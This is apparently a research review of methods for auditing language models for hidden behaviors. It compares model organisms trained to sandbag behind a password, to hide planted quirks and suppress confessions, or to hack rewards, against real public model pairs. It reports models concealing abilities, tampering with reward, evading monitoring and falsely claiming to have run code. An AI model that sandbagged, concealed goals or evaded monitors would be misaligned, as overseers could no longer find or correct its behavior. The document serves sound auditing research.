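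*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model conceals an ability during a test. The red team fine-tuned five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Supplying the password had to raise the score by at least ten percentage points, which confirmed that the model still had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

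The auditors, called the blue team, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging. They then had another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, and got two of the five right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin for each model.

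One reason for the failure was that the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's real answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. Another was that the innocent models' odd habits looked suspicious in the transcripts and the probe results. Training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the innocent models too, so it was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

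A later test of similar size went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, had a person and an automated auditing agent examine five models using Anthropic's pre-release auditing methods. They identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the other two. The three had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, which probably explains much of the difference in results, although the two tests also differed in the behavior, the auditors and the decoys. Neither test gives a reliable success rate. Taylor and colleagues point out that they had only ten organisms, including those in a practice round, and one blue team.

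The decoys are worth copying in tests on public pairs. A null pair can also be used to count false findings, but it contains nothing conspicuous that could mislead an auditor. A pair whose later checkpoint learned only a harmless but very noticeable style would be a harder test.

### AuditBench

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language-model agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor in AuditBench. They tested it with chat alone and with each of 12 added tools, in more than 11,000 audits.

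The 56 models come from combining 14 behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviors include flattery, a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests, and skepticism about AI regulation. To plant a behavior, the researchers trained the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, with the behavior. To suppress confessions, they used either SFT on rewritten answers that revealed nothing, or KTO, a preference method that also penalizes the original confessions.

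The agent did best with tools that prompted the model in unusual ways, using prompts written by a second language model. Its success rate rose from 35.5% with chat alone to 58.0% with text completion, which drops the chat format. The rate was 53.2% when the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, and 51.6% when the tool supplied the start of the model's answers. When the agent had to write the prompts for these tools itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

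The models' training mattered at least as much as the tool. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned their behavior from documents and their secrecy from SFT, compared with 22.2% on models trained with conversations and KTO. Text completion worked in more than 80% of runs on the document-trained models, perhaps because it resembles their training. On the models trained with conversations and KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark made of only one of these groups would have suggested either that auditing was nearly solved or that the tools were useless.

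Some low scores reflect the agent more than the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had text completion without a helper, it never used the tool. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It can occur on public pairs too, so a tester should keep the tool's raw output and check whether it contained the right clue.

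### The same behavior with different training

Sheshadri and colleagues did not make their models equally strong examples of each behavior, so some may be easier to audit simply because they misbehave more often. Szablewski and colleagues removed this confound in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in OLMo 2 1B in seven ways and adjusted the training until the versions showed it at similar rates. Nearly all versions of a quirk ended up within six percentage points of its reference version.

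Six of the seven methods add training to a finished model, which is how most model organisms are made. They use example conversations, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, which they call integrated training, the researchers worked the quirk into the preference data that Ai2 had used for OLMo 2 and reran the DPO stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else it learns in that stage. Of the seven methods, this is the closest to what happens in a public pair.

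The tests used 61 models, including these and a smaller set made from Gemma 3 1B, and covered several tools that read activations. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Another was the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to activations from an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest at that point. The tests also included steering with the average activation difference.

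The integrated version was among the hardest to read for every quirk with the oracle and steering, and for every quirk except the preference for Italian food with the logit lens. Otherwise, the ranking of the methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the starting model. Training noise alone doesn't explain these changes. When the researchers retrained the baking models with the data in a different order, the scores barely moved, although they checked this for only one quirk.

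In the revised version of the paper, distillation produced organisms that were even harder to audit. The researchers trained a different model, the student, on the answers of a teacher that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk in students 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. When the teacher had learned its quirk through added DPO, the rate for its students was 6.0%, below the 10.8% for integrated training. Distillation also doesn't require access to the developer's training data, so a tester can easily make a difficult organism, although a model that learned from another model's answers still has an unusual history.

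Mixing unrelated text into the training data is a popular way to weaken the traces that give an organism away, but Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with an activation oracle, mixing made the quirk clearly harder to identify twice, clearly easier twice, and made little difference four times. By contrast, an early draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* trained some of its organisms without unrelated conversations, which made tools that read activations look unrealistically good on one kind of model, so the final version used ten times as many unrelated examples as relevant ones. Mixing also weakened the traces in tests of the Activation Difference Lens, but there the added text weakened the planted beliefs too, whereas Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant. Part of the apparent benefit of mixing may therefore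 come from a fainter behavior.

These are small models with harmless quirks, and integrated training changes only one stage. Still, if organisms become harder to audit as their training becomes more like a developer's own, published success rates on organisms probably overstate how well the same tools would work on public pairs.

### Damaged organisms

Another complaint is that planting one behavior in a model damages others. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 research note, tested AuditBench models, models trained to play characters, and models that became broadly misaligned after training on harmful data. Most did almost as well as their starting models on exam questions, but they followed instructions less reliably and had less consistent preferences. In one AuditBench model based on Qwen3 14B, the share of answers with properly formatted reasoning fell from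 100% to 56%.

The most serious finding for auditing was that models leaked training text, sometimes so plainly that an auditor would hardly need a tool to find the hidden behavior. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 outputs from the document-trained Qwen models in AuditBench, using prompts that didn't mention PRISM-4, and 15.2% of the outputs referred to PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of these leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those stated the hidden behavior as established fact. For instance, when asked what had inspired the author of a book, the flattery model answered that it was PRISM-4's way of offering people personal praise.

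Some of the replies to the note are persuasive. A member of the AuditBench team explained that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, in a chat format with no markers for it, and that the main results came from the Llama models. This probably explains the broken reasoning, but not the leaks. Another commenter called several of the measures weak, because predicting web text well is little evidence of being a good assistant, and a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow exact instructions less well. The same commenter agreed that planted quirks are too conspicuous for models meant to test auditors.

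Another group replied that it had found similar leaks in many other public organisms. Its tool generates many texts from the organism, then ranks them by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. The group reported that an auditor with this tool found the hidden behavior in AuditBench models 73% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best of the original tools. Some of this advantage may come from leaks that an ordinary model wouldn't have.

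Wang and colleagues found that damage from training can make organisms harder to audit, not just easier. They examined 80 organisms from an earlier project, each of which follows a hidden rule when it makes a yes-or-no decision such as whether to buy a car. Training on one-word answers had lowered their chat scores to 86% of the original model's, and they scored only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with DPO, which did much less damage. The organisms that recovered the most general ability were also those in which the logit lens became most useful for working out the rule.

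The same pattern appeared in 19 of the organisms that Szablewski and colleagues made. The better an organism did on exam questions, the more clearly the logit lens showed its quirk, with a correlation of 0.76. A plausible explanation is that damage makes a model's activations messier in general, which would obscure the planted behavior.

But the pattern didn't hold everywhere. Wang and colleagues also trained and audited 163 organisms with biases in medical reasoning, such as favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They used a refined version of the logit lens to look for tokens related to each bias. The lens revealed more of a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less of a gender bias in models that had kept more of their chat ability (−0.40). These are correlations, so something else about the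 training could explain them, but they suggest that a tester can't correct for damage by subtracting a fixed amount from every tool's score.

It is better to limit the damage in the first place. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over SFT and suggest blending the organism's weights with the original model's:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original + *q* × organism

Setting *q* to 1 gives the organism, and setting it to 0 gives the original model. In one of the medical organisms, a *q* of 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before, while values of 0.6 or less made it too rare to be useful. At values in between, the model loses little of the behavior and regains some of the lost ability. They advise against mixing in ordinary chat data, because their organisms picked up its style and the organisms' reasoning became easier to tell from the original model's.

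A more ambitious approach is to let the behavior develop without demonstrating it. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus with reinforcement learning on 80 production tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulations, the resulting model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. This is far closer to how a developer might produce a dangerous model by accident. The drawback is less certainty about what an audit should find. The researchers chose the tasks but not the behaviors, so they had to test the model to learn what it did, and they could have missed something. For instance, they found no evidence of self-preservation or sabotage of research when they looked for them, but that doesn't rule out either one.

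### Whether a tool's ranking carries over

When choosing between tools, it wouldn't matter much if model organisms were too easy or too hard to audit, as long as the tool that did better on them also did better on ordinary models. A search found no study that ran the same tools on both and compared the rankings.

The closest study tests a single tool. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a model on a few hundred examples of a suspected behavior but let only a small random share of the adjustable weights change. A model that already has the behavior should need to change fewer weights to learn to show it openly. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3 14B, and it also worked on behaviors that nobody had planted. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. Training 5% of the adjustable weights raised this behavior to 64% of the level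 reached by training all of them. Two behaviors that an earlier search had not found in the model, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, stayed at zero.

This is encouraging, but the study didn't compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit, so it can't show whether the method would beat them on either kind of model. The auditor also has to suspect a behavior before using the method to test for it.

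Results from separate studies suggest that rankings don't carry over well. The table follows one tool, which has the model write the user's side of the conversation.

| Test | Kind of model | How the tool did |
|---|---|---|
| Planted secrets, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* | Organism | Over 90% success on two of three kinds of secret |
| AuditBench, with the agent writing the prompts | Organism | No better than chat |
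| AuditBench, with a second model writing the prompts | Organism | 53.2%, against 35.5% with chat |
| Sandbagging game, after the teams knew the answers | Organism | Did not expose the sandbaggers |
| Censored Qwen3 models | Public model | Made answers less honest |

The tool's results vary almost as much among the organisms as between the organisms and the ordinary model in the last row, so there is no single ranking that could carry over. Other tools' results also differ between organisms and ordinary models. Sparse autoencoders helped auditors find planted secrets, but Casademunt and colleagues saw no clear benefit from them on the censored models. The Activation Difference Lens identified the broad purpose of most narrow organisms but showed almost nothing on base models and their chat versions.

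A proper study would run the same tools on public pairs and model organisms, with the same auditor and number of prompts, and measure how well the two rankings of the tools agree. It would need at least four tools, because two unrelated rankings would match one time in six with three tools, but one time in 24, or about 4%, with four. With five tools, the study could also count rankings that differ only by a swap of two adjacent tools as agreeing, since unrelated rankings would be at least that close 5 times in 120, also about 4%.

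The study should also compare rankings between groups of organisms with different training. If two groups produce different rankings, at least one must differ from the ranking produced by the public pairs. The group whose ranking is closest to that of the public pairs would be the best substitute for them, and identifying it would be more useful than knowing whether organisms in general are realistic.

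### How the two sources compare

| | Public pairs | Model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the key | Always incomplete; retraining can confirm a few entries if the data are open | The planted behavior is known, but side effects and the original model's own quirks usually aren't listed |
| Realism | High, because developers trained the models for use | Often low, with damage or leaked text; better with integrated training |
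| Concealment | Rare, apart from political censorship | The makers can train it in and measure how well it works |
| Difficulty | Unknown in advance; large changes can hide small ones | Adjustable, but depends heavily on the training method |
| Independent cases | Many pairs but few families | Many behaviors, often planted in only one or two starting models |
| Cost | Free to download, but a good key takes a lot of work | A few hours of computing for a small one; far more for a large model or a repeated training stage |

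Model organisms are as easy to overcount as related public pairs. Testing an auditing method on 50 more organisms made from Llama 3.3 70B would provide little evidence about how well it works on other models.

### Which to use for which question

Model organisms are the right choice for testing whether a tool can find something a model has learned to hide, because public pairs offer so few examples. They are also better for building a tool, since a developer needs many quick tests with a clear right answer. An easy organism, such as a narrowly trained model that leaks its training text, is enough for this, because a tool that can't find the behavior there has something wrong with it.

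A company that wants to know what changed when its supplier updated a model should rely on results from public pairs, because the update may not contain a single hidden behavior, and the auditor has to notice a few important changes among many harmless ones. A tester who wants to estimate how often auditors report false findings should use both null pairs and innocent models with conspicuous habits, because the two mislead auditors in different ways.

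Neither source alone is enough to show that one tool is better than another. The tester should develop the tools on easy organisms, compare them on hard ones, such as those made by integrated training or distillation, and then freeze every setting before moving on to public pairs. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the AuditBench models, which is a sensible way to build a tool, but settings tuned on organisms may suit only organisms. If a tool wins on organisms but loses on public pairs, the tester should first check whether it was detecting traces of the training method. If it loses on organisms but keeps finding differences in public pairs, and those differences pass a retest, the tester should not discard it.

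A tester can also combine the two sources in a single test. The tester plants a behavior by altering part of the data for OLMo 2's DPO stage, as Szablewski and colleagues did, and also runs the stage with the original data. This gives three checkpoints: the SFT model, an ordinary DPO model and an altered DPO model. Comparing the two DPO models shows whether the tool can find the planted behavior in isolation. Comparing the SFT model with the altered DPO model shows whether the tool can still find it among all the other changes that DPO makes. If the tool finds the behavior only in the first comparison, it has a problem that an ordinary model organism would not have revealed.

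The tester can also remove a behavior that arose naturally, as Xiao and Aranguri partly did with OLMo 2 7B. For now, both designs are practical mainly with Ai2's models. A group that can run only one kind of test should choose the altered DPO stage, since it gives the answer key an entry that is known for certain, and nearly everything else in the pair comes from real post-training. It won't show how well a tool works against deliberate concealment unless the group also trains the model to conceal, which would make it less like an ordinary release.
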